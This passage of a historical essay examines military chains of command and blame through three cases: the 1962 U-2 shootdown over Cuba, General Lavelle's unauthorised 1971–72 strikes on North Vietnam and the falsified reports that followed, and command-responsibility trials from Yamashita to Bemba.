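Cuban gunners did fire at low-flying American planes on 27 October, on Castro's orders, and Cuban radio boasted of the U-2's destruction. The next day Khrushchev blamed the Cubans. "You shot down one such plane yesterday," he wrote in his *Letter from Khrushchev to Fidel Castro* (1962), and he asked for restraint. In his reply, *Letter from Fidel Castro to Khrushchev* (1962), Castro took responsibility for his order to the artillery and defended it, but he left the Soviets to account for the missile, writing that "the Soviet military leadership" could explain how the plane was shot down.

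Castro's part in the event was indirect. Dobbs reports that Castro visited the Soviet headquarters on the evening of 26 October and persuaded the generals to switch on their air defence radars, without which they could not have tracked Anderson. That is very different from ordering them to fire. The Center for a Free Cuba (2022), an advocacy group, quotes Brian Latell's opinion that Khrushchev nevertheless believed, probably until his death, that Castro had personally ordered the shot.

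Latell's claim is hard to reconcile with what Khrushchev was told. At 10.45 a.m. on 28 October, Malinovsky signed a report to him that named a Soviet regiment. Khrushchev's aide Oleg Troyanovsky recalled his alarm that a middle-ranking Soviet commander had given the order. Minutes of the Soviet leadership from the end of the crisis, held by the Wilson Center (1962), record Khrushchev dictating a telegram to Pliyev but don't include its text. Khrushchev may have written "you" to mean everyone defending the island, or found it easier to scold Castro than to admit that his own officers had fired. He may also have thought that Castro had persuaded them to fire.

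### Malinovsky's report and rebuke

The report to Khrushchev, catalogued as *Memorandum from S. P. Ivanov and R. Malinovsky to N. S. Khrushchev* (1962), is only a few sentences long. Malinovsky gave the plane's route and said that two missiles of the 507th Anti-aircraft Missile Regiment had destroyed it to keep the photographs out of American hands. He did not say who ordered the shot or mention Pliyev, Grechko or Garbuz. He also did not say that anyone had broken the rules, although the rules did not allow a shot for the reason he gave. He closed by noting eight American violations of Cuban airspace that day, which reads like an excuse. Still, the report dates from the day after the shot, and the motive in it matches the one Garbuz gave decades later.

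At 4 p.m. Malinovsky wrote to Pliyev that "you were too hasty in shooting down the US U-2", since an agreement to avert an attack on Cuba was emerging. In the next sentence he ordered Pliyev to start dismantling the missiles. He threatened no punishment and asked for no explanation.

Malinovsky did not ratify the shooting, since ratification requires a decision to approve the act and he criticised it. Two and a half hours later he also grounded Pliyev's fighters, to prevent collisions with American planes. But he criticised only the timing. Calling the shot "too hasty" treated it as a subordinate's poor use of a power he held, and left open that the same shot would have been acceptable in another week. Malinovsky also addressed Pliyev as the man who had fired, although Pliyev had been out of reach. He may not have known this, or he may have held the commander answerable for his deputies.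 He also had reasons to avoid pursuing the matter, because he needed Pliyev to carry out the withdrawal and an inquiry might have brought up those unanswered requests.

### Where the blame belongs

Grechko and Garbuz bear most of the responsibility. They chose to kill a man over photographs, knowing that the decision was Pliyev's. Their best excuse is that, as far as the evidence shows, nobody had told them how close a settlement was. Lieutenant Aleksei Riapenko, who pressed the button, has a stronger excuse. He later said, "I just happened to be at the end of the chain," and he could not have known that the order came from Grechko rather than Pliyev.

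Pliyev kept the decision to fire for himself, then left his post without saying who should make it in his absence. He was ill, but a one-sentence order to hold fire if his deputies could not find him would have been enough.

Malinovsky's fault is greater than his mild telegram suggests, and Khrushchev shares it because he approved Pliyev's plan. They had put troops with nuclear weapons on an island from which, as Garbuz said, the generals could not reach Moscow in the time available. Under mission command, a superior accepts such delays because the officer on the spot sees the situation best. But the generals in Cuba could not see the negotiations that made the shot so dangerous. An American spy plane flight was also predictable, and Pliyev had asked what to do about it. The shot was still not Malinovsky's act, but he left his subordinates to settle a question he should have answered.

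### How the attribution changed

For years outsiders had little chance of learning any of this. Raymond Garthoff, in *Cuban Missile Crisis*, describes the few Soviet accounts from the two decades before 1985 as brief and carefully limited, and says they did not even name Khrushchev. The rebuke to Pliyev was still secret when Garthoff translated Malinovsky's report, but he knew its wording from Russian sources, including a 1994 military history that the defence ministry's institute had printed in thirty copies. The Russian presidential archive released the telegram itself in April 2002, according to the record for Malinovsky's message.

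These documents established that a Soviet regiment had fired and that Moscow was displeased. The names of Grechko and Garbuz came from the veterans' recollections, and neither man appears in the messages between Moscow and Pliyev. A dated copy of the order not to use S-75s would show whether the generals defied Moscow's orders that morning or only Pliyev's.

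## General Lavelle's bombing of North Vietnam, 1971–72

In 1972 the US Air Force removed General John Lavelle, who commanded its forces in Vietnam from Saigon, for ordering 28 unauthorised strikes on North Vietnam and causing his crews to file false reports about them. Grechko and Garbuz admitted that nobody had ordered them to fire, but Lavelle insisted until his death in 1979 that his superiors had authorised what he did. White House tapes later showed that President Richard Nixon had privately wanted such strikes, but his clearest approval dates from February 1972, three months after the first of them.

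### The protective reaction rule

The United States stopped its regular bombing of North Vietnam in 1968 but kept sending unarmed reconnaissance planes over it. American officials believed that the North had agreed to leave these planes alone. When the North shot one down within a month, fighters began to escort them, with permission to attack any air defence site that fired. The Air Force called such an attack a protective reaction strike. The permission later covered sites whose radar had locked on to a plane, because a receiver in the cockpit could detect the lock before a missile was launched. *Examining the Lavelle Affair 54 Years Later* (Clodfelter, 2026) quotes the rule in force when Lavelle took command in the summer of 1971. Below the twentieth parallel, fighters could strike a missile or anti-aircraft gun site that "fires at or is activated against" American aircraft.

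In late 1971 the North Vietnamese connected their missile sites to the long-range radars that guided their fighters. A missile crew could now track a plane while keeping its own radar off until the last moment, so pilots got little or no warning. Two American planes went down in December, apparently because of this tactic. Lavelle concluded that the network was always "activated against" any American plane over the North, and that his crews could therefore attack without waiting. He also had strikes planned beforehand, down to the routes and aiming points.

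Lavelle had good reason to fear for his crews, but he read the rules as always permitting a pilot over the North to attack, so the condition for attacking no longer restricted anything. Even that reading did not account for all his targets. He bombed airfields, and Correll (2006) reports that some crews hit trucks or supply areas. However, Clodfelter points out that Lavelle refused to attack sixty tanks because they were not air defences. Lavelle acknowledged that some of his interpretations were "probably beyond the literal intention of the rules".

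### From a sergeant's letter to the Senate

Sergeant Lonnie Franks was an intelligence specialist at Udorn air base in Thailand, in the wing that flew 25 of the 28 strikes. On 25 January 1972 he debriefed two airmen who said that nobody had fired at them but that they had instructions to report enemy fire. His supervisor told him to invent the details and "make it look real". After an officer confirmed the instruction, Franks wrote that the crew had met 10 to 15 rounds of anti-aircraft fire. He felt unable to complain to the wing's inspector general, who was also its deputy commander and already knew. A month later Franks wrote to Harold Hughes, a senator from Franks's home state of Iowa.

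*Trials of Command* (White, 2011) dates the letter to 25 February. It reached General John Ryan, the Air Force chief of staff, on 8 March, and the Air Force inspector general, Louis Wilson, left for Saigon the next day. Wilson interviewed everyone from Franks to Lavelle. Judging by the published rules, he found that Lavelle had ordered 28 missions that broke them, a total of 147 sorties (flights by a single aircraft). *Violating Reality* (Clodfelter, 2016) compares this with the 25,000 to 40,000 sorties that Lavelle's command flew in the same four months.

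Ryan recalled Lavelle on 23 March and met him three days later. According to White, Ryan conceded that the charge of breaking the rules was partly unjustified, but said that the false reports required him to act. Lavelle could retire or stay on as a major general, two ranks lower. He spent four days trying to see the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, or the secretary of the Air Force, but neither would meet him. He retired on 7 April, and the Pentagon cited "personal and health reasons". After a congressman demanded an inquiry, Ryan admitted that he had relieved Lavelle because of "irregularities in the conduct of his command responsibilities", in a statement that the House Armed Services Committee put on record.

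Ryan told that committee in June that Laird, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Pacific Command had all assured him that they had not authorized any departure from the rules. Any of them who had done so would have shared the blame. In September the Senate Armed Services Committee held hearings on Lavelle's retirement rank. Admiral Thomas Moorer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and General Creighton Abrams, Lavelle's superior in Saigon, testified that they knew of nothing that would have led him to read the rules as he did. Ryan recommended that Lavelle retire as a lieutenant general, with three stars. The committee voted 14 to 2 to leave him a major general, with two stars.

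### Who authorised the strikes

Nixon had treated protective reaction as a pretext before Lavelle went to Saigon. *It's a bad rap for him* (Moss and Nichter, 2010) transcribes a conversation from early 1971 in which Nixon told Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, that the label would let them bomb other targets. That September he wanted a couple of targets from Moorer and asked who would prove that the North had not fired first. But he was asking for particular raids, and his remarks did not give field commanders standing permission for such raids. Washington could also suspend the rules when it chose. American planes flew 1,000 planned sorties against the North in the last week of December 1971, and the restrictions returned the day after they ended.

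Laird and Lavelle talked privately in Saigon, in early November according to Clodfelter and on 8 December according to Correll. Lavelle said Laird told him to interpret the rules liberally, not to ask Washington to change them, and to count on his support. Lavelle said he told Abrams, who agreed. Lavelle's deputy also told him about a conference in Honolulu, where General John Vogt, speaking for the Joint Chiefs, had complained that commanders were too cautious and promised not to question their aiming points. Vogt later said that he had told the conference to abide by the rules, and that crews could respond with unlimited force only after the enemy had fired. Both accounts could be accurate, because Vogt could have promised not to question aiming points without permitting unprovoked attacks.

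Moorer's part is also in dispute. Lavelle said that Moorer had suggested the 8 November raid on Quang Lang airfield, expecting the defenders to fire. Moorer denied telling him to plan the raid in advance. The defenders did fire there, and at Dong Hoi airfield the day before, so these two strikes came closer to following the rule than most of the others. At the time, Ryan complained only about poor bombing, but he later condemned both raids as violations.

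In January the Joint Chiefs gave Lavelle's command a much less encouraging answer. On 5 January, with Abrams's personal approval, the command had bombed a radar station at Moc Chau that had been guiding enemy fighters. Aloysius Casey, an Air Force veteran, and his son Patrick, a lawyer, write in *Lavelle, Nixon, and the White House Tapes* (2007) that the Chiefs conceded the logic of the attack but replied that they were "constrained by the specific operating authorities as written". Clodfelter adds that they told Abrams not to do it again. The Air Force left Moc Chau off its list of 28 strikes, but Lavelle ordered 26 of those after the Chiefs had answered in writing that the rules still applied.

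The next strike on the list hit Dong Hoi again on 23 January, after intelligence reported that a fighter was on its way there to threaten American B-52 bombers. Lavelle recalled that Abrams had approved the strike, but Abrams told the Senate he remembered little about it. Moorer praised the raid to Nixon as an example to follow. His praise counts as ratification only if he knew that the defenders had not fired, and it is unclear whether he did.

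Nixon's instructions came after that raid. On 2 February he told Moorer and Laird that he understood protective reaction was "being interpreted very, very broadly" and that he wanted to be sure it was. Moss and Nichter place the decision in another exchange at this meeting, when Nixon said that commanders should not have to wait for a missile site to fire. But he was talking about what would happen once the North launched its expected offensive, which began on 30 March, a week after Lavelle's recall.

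The next day Ellsworth Bunker, the ambassador to South Vietnam, asked Nixon for authority to bomb missile sites. In the State Department's transcript, Bunker explains that the existing authority covered sites that had fired or locked on, and Nixon replies that protective reaction "should include preventive-reaction". Nixon, who was about to visit China and wanted no publicity, said Abrams could hit missile sites and added, "Do it, but don't say it." This is the best evidence that the president approved of what Lavelle was doing. It also suggests that the earlier strikes had gone beyond the rules, because Bunker was asking on Abrams's behalf, and Abrams would not have needed to ask for authority he thought he already had.

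Moorer then sent commanders a secret message. The Los Angeles Times' *Decades-long push for a general's exoneration gains new urgency* dates it to 7 February and says it authorised strikes on the North under certain conditions. White says it was the only formal notice Lavelle received of Nixon's decision. On 21 March, the day after Wilson finished his report, Moorer withdrew the permission, citing press attention.

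According to Clodfelter, 70 per cent of the 28 strikes (about twenty) took place after Nixon asked for daily reports in early February, and about eight took place before.

| Date | Strikes on the list | What Lavelle's superiors had told him |
|---|---|---|
| 7–8 November 1971 | 2 | Moorer's suggestion, by Lavelle's account |
| 23 January 1972 | 1 | Laird's promise of support and Abrams's approval, both by Lavelle's account, but also the Joint Chiefs' reply about Moc Chau |
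| 24 January to early February | about 5 | The same promise and the same reply |
| Early February to 8 March | about 20 | Nixon's decision of 3 February, through Moorer's secret message |

Nixon's February decision therefore cannot have authorised the first eight raids. It helps Lavelle's case on the later ones only to the extent that he had heard of it and attacked only missile sites. The Air Force was unfair to him about at least two of the later raids, because its list included attacks on artillery on 16–17 February that Nixon had approved.

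On 14 June Nixon privately asked Kissinger whether Lavelle was a scapegoat, and Kissinger said that the general "had reason to believe" that they wanted aggressive steps. On 29 June Nixon told reporters that Lavelle had exceeded his authority and that it was proper to relieve and retire him. The public statement is weak evidence, because Nixon faced an election and had an obvious reason to make it. But the private remarks don't prove as much as Lavelle's supporters claim. Nixon began the 14 June conversation by asking who Lavelle was. He remembered giving instructions to Laird, and in October he said only that Lavelle had "apparently" known of them.

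### How a remark became a false report

Lavelle was in his command post on 23 January when the crew leaving Dong Hoi radioed that they had hit the target and met no enemy reaction. He said they could not report "no reaction". He later told Congress he had meant that the enemy's radars had reacted by tracking the planes, and that he should have said so. He also gave a simpler reason: the command's authority was for protective reaction, "so we had to report there was some enemy action". His director of operations, Major General Alton Slay, remembered him saying, "You have got to show 'hostile reaction.'" Slay told Colonel Charles Gabriel, the wing commander at Udorn, to report a reaction every time, whether or not there had been one.

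The analysts at Udorn then had to fill in the standard mission report, the OPREP-4, which offered four kinds of enemy reaction: missiles, anti-aircraft guns, small arms and fighters. It had no entry for radar, and nobody at Udorn knew of Lavelle's theory about radars, so the analysts chose anti-aircraft guns and made up the details. The form's design explains the invented gunfire but not everything Franks described. When crews had bombed trucks or supplies, analysts sometimes recorded a missile or gun site as the target and invented the coordinates and the damage. Lavelle's remark had been about the enemy's reaction, and following it did not require inventing targets or damage.

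Gabriel also sent Slay a second, accurate report on each strike through a restricted channel. Slay gave the accurate reports to Lavelle, who forwarded them to Abrams. From February, summaries also went to Laird and Nixon. The false reports therefore did not deceive the men directly above Lavelle. Gabriel guessed at the time that the standard report was false because it went to many people who had no need to know the truth.

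Falsifying a record usually suggests that the person knew he was doing something forbidden. That inference is weaker here because Lavelle's superiors had the real results and wanted secrecy themselves. The Air Force had also kept double reports when Nixon secretly bombed Cambodia in 1969. But the superiors' desire for secrecy cannot explain how the false reporting began, since Lavelle made his remark eleven days before Nixon told Bunker to keep the strikes quiet.

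Lavelle probably did not know what the forms contained. He said he had never seen one until Wilson showed him a copy. He then asked three of his staff to reconcile the forms with the missions he had been ordering, and stopped the strikes when they could not. Slay testified that Lavelle knew crews would report a reaction whether or not there had been one, "because he directed it". Slay had passed on the instruction, so he had an interest in saying this. Clodfelter also found Slay unreliable on the Moc Chau raid, because Slay placed Lavelle in the United States at the time, while Abrams's taped conversations show that Lavelle was in Saigon.

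However, Lavelle repeated his ban on reporting "no reaction" at other times, and Gabriel remembered him bringing up the radio call of 23 January at a conference, perhaps teasingly. He had forbidden a true statement without telling anyone what to write in its place. He also knew that Slay was getting special reports of the actual bomb damage, which should have made him wonder what was in the ordinary ones. There is no good evidence that he ordered anyone to invent gunfire, but he made honest reporting nearly impossible and did not check how his men responded.

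Fred Buzhardt, the Defense Department's general counsel, concluded that he could not prove an intent to deceive, because the wing had told its superiors the truth. He added that the 23 January mission was the only one on which he could prove there had been no enemy fire. Clodfelter infers that the reports may not have been wrong, since crews can easily miss fire from the ground. That may be true of some reports, but a report of ten rounds of gunfire that an analyst made up is false even if someone on the ground was shooting.

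### What emerged after 2002

The National Archives released Nixon tapes in 2002 and 2003, but Correll's detailed 2006 account still relied on the hearings and later interviews. The following year, the Caseys' article connected the tapes with Lavelle's case. Laird then wrote to the magazine that published it, confirming that he had authorised Lavelle to apply the rules liberally. According to Ryan, Laird had denied this in 1972, but by 2007 he had little to lose by admitting it. Patrick Casey, the Lavelle family's lawyer, also used the Freedom of Information Act to obtain secret Pentagon cables, including Moorer's message of February 1972.

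In October 2009, White reports, the Air Force Board for Correction of Military Records found that Nixon had approved strikes on missile sites and agreed to call them protective reactions. It also found that Laird, with the agreement of senior commanders, had told Lavelle to read the rules liberally. The board recommended restoring Lavelle's fourth star, and President Obama nominated him for the rank in August 2010. James Woolsey, who had been the Senate committee's chief counsel in 1972, supported the restoration. The Los Angeles Times' *Fight to vindicate general dies in the Senate* (2010) quotes his letter to the committee, in which he wrote that its members had lacked the necessary information in 1972.

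The original inquiries looked mainly at the wrong part of the chain of command. Wilson could question anyone in Saigon or Udorn, but the people best placed to have authorised Lavelle to exceed the published rules were in Washington, and their records were secret tapes and cables. Ryan asked them whether they had done so and accepted their denials. By the four tests of a record, the tapes are far better evidence than those denials, because they date from the time of the strikes, when the speakers were not yet defending themselves. According to Clodfelter, the senators of 1972 did not even have Wilson's report. They could establish that Lavelle had exceeded his written orders, but they had no sound basis for concluding that nobody had told him to.

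### The refusal of 2010 and Clodfelter's reply

The Senate Armed Services Committee refused the nomination on 20 December 2010. It never voted, and the nomination lapsed when Congress adjourned that week. Its chairman, Carl Levin, and its senior Republican, John McCain, had explained their objections in a letter to the defence secretary. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Clearing the Air on Lavelle* (2023) summarises it:

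- The tapes were not sufficient proof of authority, and official Air Force histories contradicted the claim that Lavelle had received it outside normal channels.
- Lavelle had ordered seven strikes between 17 February and 1 March, when Nixon was in China and wanted no bombing of the North.
- Abrams had been under orders not to attack the radar at Moc Chau, yet Lavelle authorised a similar mission days later.
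- Laird's letter of 2007 conflicted with a 2008 biography, in which he disagreed with Abrams's request for authority to make such strikes.
- The Air Force had given too little weight to the false reports.

Kissinger also told the Los Angeles Times that the president had not authorised any of the bombing, and that most changes to the rules did not apply before 1 March. Charles Stevenson, a former member of the committee's staff, said there was no evidence that anyone had turned the Oval Office conversations into formal orders.

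Clodfelter, an emeritus professor at the National War College, argues that the committee neglected Nixon's habit of making decisions through private channels. Nixon had ordered the bombing of Cambodia without telling the secretary of the Air Force or Ryan, so the lack of a formal order proves little, which is a fair answer to Stevenson. Clodfelter also points out that Nixon received daily updates on the strikes during the China trip and that no complaint reached Abrams or Lavelle. The lack of complaint is weaker evidence than approval would be, but it does suggest that Nixon was more concerned about publicity than about the bombing itself.

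Clodfelter also criticizes the generals who testified against Lavelle. Ryan told the senators that the linked radars dated from 1967, then admitted under questioning that the system might have developed further by 1971. Abrams said that Lavelle had acted improperly but could not recall any violation. On 6 January 1972, Abrams had sent the Pacific commander a message, copied to Moorer and Ryan, warning that the linked radars left pilots almost no time to escape and that "this tactic must be countered". Clodfelter takes this message as proof that Abrams accepted Lavelle's definition of "activated against".

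The passage Clodfelter quotes does not support so strong a claim. Abrams described a danger and asked for action, and four weeks later Bunker was still requesting the authority on his behalf. Clodfelter's conclusion that Lavelle "acted as he was ordered" is also too strong. There is no known order for most of the strikes, and if the rules had already allowed them, as Clodfelter also argues, Nixon would have had no reason to change the rules in secret.

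The documents support the claim that Lavelle had a loose mandate. Laird encouraged him to stretch the rules and told him not to ask for new ones. Under the American Law Institute's test, Lavelle had a good claim to authority for attacks on missile and gun sites after Moorer's February message, because he could reasonably believe that his superiors wanted them. His claim is weakest for the strikes of late January, which came soon after the Joint Chiefs had objected to the attack on Moc Chau. Abrams received accurate reports, and Nixon and Laird let Lavelle take the blame for bombing that they had encouraged, so he was not fighting the private war that newspapers alleged in 1972.

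The Air Force asked William Webster, a former FBI director, to review the case in 2011. He concluded in 2015 that Lavelle's superiors had given implicit and oral approval for the strikes, but that Lavelle bore "some responsibility" for the false reports because he had not made his meaning clear. White goes further and holds that the reports alone justified Lavelle's removal. That view is defensible, but the punishment was very uneven. Slay and Gabriel passed on an instruction to report a reaction whatever had happened, and both later became four-star generals. According to Correll, most senators accepted that Lavelle's subordinates could not tell how high up his orders came from. Franks left intelligence work after a newspaper story made him easy to identify, and the Air Force made him a clerk typist.

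The records board ruled for Lavelle again in 2016. In December 2024 Congress raised him to lieutenant general, the rank Ryan had proposed in 1972. Rodriguez (2025), a retired Air Force lawyer who had campaigned for Lavelle, asked whether this was only honorary. A Pentagon official replied that it was an actual advancement and would change Lavelle's official record. Clodfelter is still asking Congress for Lavelle's fourth star.

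## Commanders tried for crimes they denied ordering

Lavelle's case depended on whether his superiors had authorised the strikes. In war crimes trials, prosecutors often do not need to prove an order, because under command responsibility a commander can be convicted for failing to prevent or punish crimes by his subordinates. Prosecutors used this doctrine against General Tomoyuki Yamashita in 1945, Captain Ernest Medina in 1971, and Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician with his own army, in a case that ended in 2018. All three men denied ordering the crimes. Each court considered what the man could control and what he knew, which are also the philosophers' conditions for blame, but the courts applied very different tests.

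### Yamashita in the Philippines

Yamashita took command of the Japanese army in the Philippines on 9 October 1944, less than two weeks before American troops landed. Over the following months, Japanese forces murdered, raped and starved civilians and prisoners across the islands. The United Nations War Crimes Commission's *Trial of General Tomoyuki Yamashita* (1948) records the prosecution's claim that these forces massacred more than 25,000 people in the Batangas area alone.

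Five American generals, none of them a lawyer, tried Yamashita in Manila. They heard 286 witnesses and admitted hearsay. When the prosecution finished and the defence asked for time to prepare its case, the generals gave the defence until the next morning.

The evidence that Yamashita had ordered the massacres was poor. Narciso Lapus, a Filipino, said his employer, General Artemio Ricarte, who worked with the Japanese, had told him of an order to wipe out the population. Joaquin Galang said he had been present when Yamashita refused to revoke it, with Ricarte's grandson interpreting. The grandson testified that he had never interpreted such a conversation. The defence also produced documents suggesting that Lapus and Galang had been collaborators, which would have given them a reason to please the Americans.

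There was better evidence that Yamashita had given his commanders a loose mandate. He admitted that he had ordered the suppression of armed guerrillas and left the methods to his commanders. The prosecutor argued that such an order was bound to end in massacres unless someone supervised it. Yamashita's chief legal officer, Hideo Nishiharu, testified that in December 1944 he told Yamashita there was no time to try the large number of suspected guerrillas being held, and proposed leaving their punishment to his officers and the military police. Nishiharu said Yamashita "just nodded", and about 600 people were then put to death without trial. Yamashita denied the conversation, but if it took place, his nod was close to an order.

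The defence had a stronger case on control. More than 30,000 troops in the islands did not answer to Yamashita when he arrived. He did not take over the naval troops in Manila, who did much of the killing there, until January 1945. Two officers testified that he could direct those troops' operations but not discipline them. He had ordered his forces to leave the city, and American attacks had cut his communications. The prosecution replied that many atrocities took place very close to his headquarters, and that he had made no adequate effort to find out what his men were doing.

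On 7 December 1945 the generals found Yamashita guilty. They held that a commander may be criminally liable if crimes such as murder are widespread and he makes "no effective attempt" to find out about them and stop them, though they thought it absurd to call him a murderer because one of his soldiers commits a murder. They did not find that Yamashita had ordered the crimes. In a dissent reprinted by the United Nations War Crimes Commission, Justice Wiley Rutledge of the US Supreme Court pointed out that they had made no express finding that he knew of them either. Yamashita's lawyers asked for clemency, arguing that the verdict described ordinary negligence at worst and had "created a new crime".

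The Supreme Court let the conviction stand in February 1946. Chief Justice Harlan Stone wrote that the laws of war would largely fail to protect civilians and prisoners if commanders could go unpunished for failing to take reasonable measures. Yamashita therefore had a duty to take the measures that were "within his power and appropriate in the circumstances". Stone left the generals to decide whether the evidence showed that Yamashita had breached this duty. In dissent, Justice Frank Murphy said the charge amounted to the victors judging Yamashita "by the disorganisation which we ourselves created in large part". Murphy added that the problem would be entirely different if Yamashita had had some knowledge of the crimes. The Army hanged Yamashita later that month.

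Stone's principle is sound, but the generals applied it badly. A footnote to his opinion cites a 1901 American military ruling that an officer is not guilty of failing to prevent a murder unless he had "the power to prevent" it. Yet the generals never said which measures Yamashita could have taken, or when. They could have built a narrower and much safer case on Nishiharu's testimony.

The verdict remained controversial, partly because of what *World War II Trials* calls "an ill-worded opinion" that the lay court wrote without being asked. Frank Reel, one of the defence lawyers, attacked the trial in a book. Whitney's *The Case of General Yamashita* (1949), a memorandum by an American general, objected to how Reel used the dissents. By then, an American tribunal at Nuremberg, trying senior German officers in the High Command case, had adopted a narrower standard than the broadest reading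 of the verdict. The tribunal required a "personal dereliction" by the commander, meaning either an act directly traceable to him or a failure of supervision bad enough to be criminal negligence.

### Medina and Calley at My Lai

On the morning of 16 March 1968, about a hundred American soldiers under Captain Ernest Medina attacked a Vietnamese hamlet they called My Lai 4. They expected an enemy battalion but found women, children and old men. They met no resistance and killed several hundred people. Army investigators later put the number at 347, and the Vietnamese memorial lists 504 for the whole village.

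Lieutenant William Calley, who led one of the platoons, had villagers rounded up and shot, many of them in a ditch. At his court martial he said he was obeying Medina. By his account, at a briefing the evening before, Medina told the company to kill everyone in the village, and he repeated the order by radio when captives were slowing the platoon down. Medina denied both claims. He testified that a soldier had asked whether they should kill women and children, and that he had answered no and told the men to use common sense.

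Medina had given his instructions orally, and the men who heard them disagreed about what he said. Some recalled an order to kill everybody, while others recalled an order to destroy the village that didn't mention its inhabitants. Soldiers who had killed civilians had the same interest as Calley in remembering an order to kill, so the most useful witnesses are those who had killed none. Harry Stanley, who refused when Calley told him to shoot villagers, told Army investigators that he too had understood Medina to mean everyone. His account is fairly strong evidence of how the briefing sounded, but weaker evidence of what Medina said.

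The Army appointed Lieutenant General William Peers to find out why its first investigations had uncovered nothing, and his inquiry questioned about 400 people. It reported in March 1970 that Medina had planned and supervised an unlawful operation. He had told his men to burn the houses, kill the livestock and destroy the food, and had by implication directed them to kill anyone they found. This account differed from both Calley's and Medina's. The inquiry also faulted Medina's superiors. The plan assumed, on bad intelligence, that the civilians would have left for market by seven o'clock, and nobody had said what to do with those who stayed.

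Orders were no clearer inside the hamlet. Dennis Conti, one of Calley's men, testified that Calley left him and Paul Meadlo with a group of villagers and told them to "take care of" them. Calley came back and asked why they had not done it. Meadlo answered that they were watching over the villagers, and Calley said that he wanted them dead. By Conti's account, Calley made the order explicit only because the men had taken his first instruction innocently. If Meadlo had guessed what Calley meant and fired at once, Calley could later have claimed that he had only asked the men to guard the villagers.

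The jury convicted Calley in March 1971 of murdering at least 22 people. The jurors did not have to decide whether Medina had given the order, because the judge had instructed them that an order to kill unresisting captives would be unlawful.

Medina's own court martial began that August. The prosecutors argued that he had learned during the morning what his men were doing and had let them continue. He had a radio and was never far from the hamlet. The prosecutors did not try to prove that he had ordered the killings. Medina said that he had stayed outside the hamlet for most of the morning, had not known of the massacre until it was nearly over, and had then ordered a ceasefire.

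By the end of Medina's trial, the main charge was involuntary manslaughter. The judge, Colonel Kenneth Howard, told the jury that a commander is responsible if he actually knows that his troops are committing or about to commit a war crime and wrongfully fails to act. Presence at the scene without knowledge was not enough. The jury acquitted Medina after about an hour.

Howard's instruction was narrower than the Army's 1956 field manual, which also held a commander responsible if he should have known of the crimes from reports or by other means. It was much narrower than the test applied to Yamashita, who was executed for failing to discover crimes across an archipelago while he was in the mountains with broken communications. Medina had a working radio and was within earshot of the shooting, but he was acquitted because the jury was not sure when he knew. The acquittal may still have been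 right on the evidence, since the prosecutors had to prove beyond reasonable doubt when he knew. But some months later, at his brigade commander's trial, Medina admitted lying to that commander about the number of civilian dead, which makes his account of what he knew less credible.

Calley was the only soldier convicted over the massacre. His life sentence was reduced to ten years, and he spent about three and a half years in custody, mostly confined to his quarters. He deserved the conviction, but it was wrong that he bore it alone when Peers had named some thirty people, up to the division's commander, for their part in the killings or the cover-up.

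### The test today

In 1998, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia set out the modern elements of command responsibility in a case about Čelebići, a prison camp in Bosnia where guards had killed and tortured Serb detainees. Prosecutors had to prove that the accused was the perpetrators' superior, knew or had reason to know of the crimes, and failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent them or punish the perpetrators. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), is built on the same elements.

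The superior must have **effective control**, meaning the material ability to prevent or punish the crimes. Formal rank is neither necessary nor sufficient. Zdravko Mucić had no clear written appointment at Čelebići, but the judges convicted him because he ran the camp. They acquitted Zejnil Delalić, who coordinated Bosnian forces in the area, because he had influence over the camp but did not command it. This requirement addresses Murphy's complaint about Yamashita, at least in principle, because a court must now ask whether the accused could have disciplined the troops.

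The tribunal's statute covered a superior who "knew or had reason to know". Its appeal judges held in 2001 that a superior had reason to know only if he had information that put him on notice. The information did not have to describe a crime. Being told that certain soldiers were violent or unstable, or had been drinking before a mission, could be enough. But he had no general duty to seek out such information. Article 28 makes a military commander liable if he "should have known", and the ICC judges who sent Bemba's case to trial in 2009 read this as requiring a commander to actively keep himself informed.

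**Measures.** The superior must take necessary and reasonable measures within his power to prevent the crimes, stop them or refer them to the authorities for prosecution. These duties are separate, so a commander who could have prevented a massacre remains liable even if he punishes the soldiers afterwards.

Article 28 treats civilian superiors, who can include ministers and company directors, more leniently. The University of Nottingham's *Superior / subordinate relationship (military)* reproduces the text, under which they are liable only if they knew of the crimes or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" them, and only if the crimes concerned activities within their effective responsibility and control. The usual justification is that an army gives its officers disciplinary powers and reporting channels that most employers lack.

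| Test | What the superior must have known |
|---|---|
| Yamashita's judges, 1945 | No finding of knowledge needed if the crimes were widespread and he made no effective attempt to discover them |
| Medina's judge, 1971 | Actual knowledge |
| Čelebići, 1998–2001 | Knew, or had information that put him on notice |
| Article 28, military commanders | Knew or should have known |
| Article 28, civilian superiors | Knew, or consciously disregarded clear information |

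The difference matters most for superiors who arrange not to hear about crimes. A military commander who tells his officers not to bother him with the details can be liable under Article 28 because he should have known about their crimes. A civilian who says the same thing early enough may never receive clear information to disregard. A court might treat her instruction itself as conscious disregard, but the article's wording does not obviously allow this.

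A commander can also break the law without meeting this test. The Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Duty of commanders* stresses that commanders have obligations under humanitarian law beyond those the ICC can punish them for breaching.

### Bemba at the International Criminal Court

In October 2002 Bemba, who led a party called the MLC in the north-west of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, sent troops into the neighbouring Central African Republic to help its president, Ange-Félix Patassé, fight a rebellion. Over four and a half months the troops raped, murdered and looted, while Bemba stayed mainly in Congo.

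In March 2016 the trial judges convicted him as a military commander. They found that he had effective control, since he was commander-in-chief of the force and could send it in, withdraw it and discipline its members. They also found that he actually knew of the crimes. He was in touch with his field commander by radio and telephone, and had intelligence reports and press coverage of the crimes. He had taken some measures, including inquiries, a public warning to the troops and a court martial of seven soldiers for looting, but the judges thought these fell far short of what he could have done. They later sentenced him to 18 years in prison.

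The appeal judges reversed the conviction by three votes to two on 8 June 2018. The ICC's *Summary of the Appeal Judgment* (2018) explains that the majority first removed the criminal acts that the prosecutor had not properly charged, which left one murder, the rapes of twenty people and five acts of pillage. It then found seven errors in the trial judges' reasoning about his measures. The most important were these:

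- They had not properly appreciated how hard it was for a remote commander to investigate crimes in a foreign country, where he depended on the local authorities.
- They had found that he made no effort to refer the allegations to those authorities, without addressing his argument that he had written to them.
- They had held it against him that he wanted to protect his troops' reputation, although a measure can be reasonable whatever the motive.
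- They had blamed him for inquiries that others carried out poorly.
- They had said that he should have moved his troops away from civilians, a measure that no charging document had mentioned.

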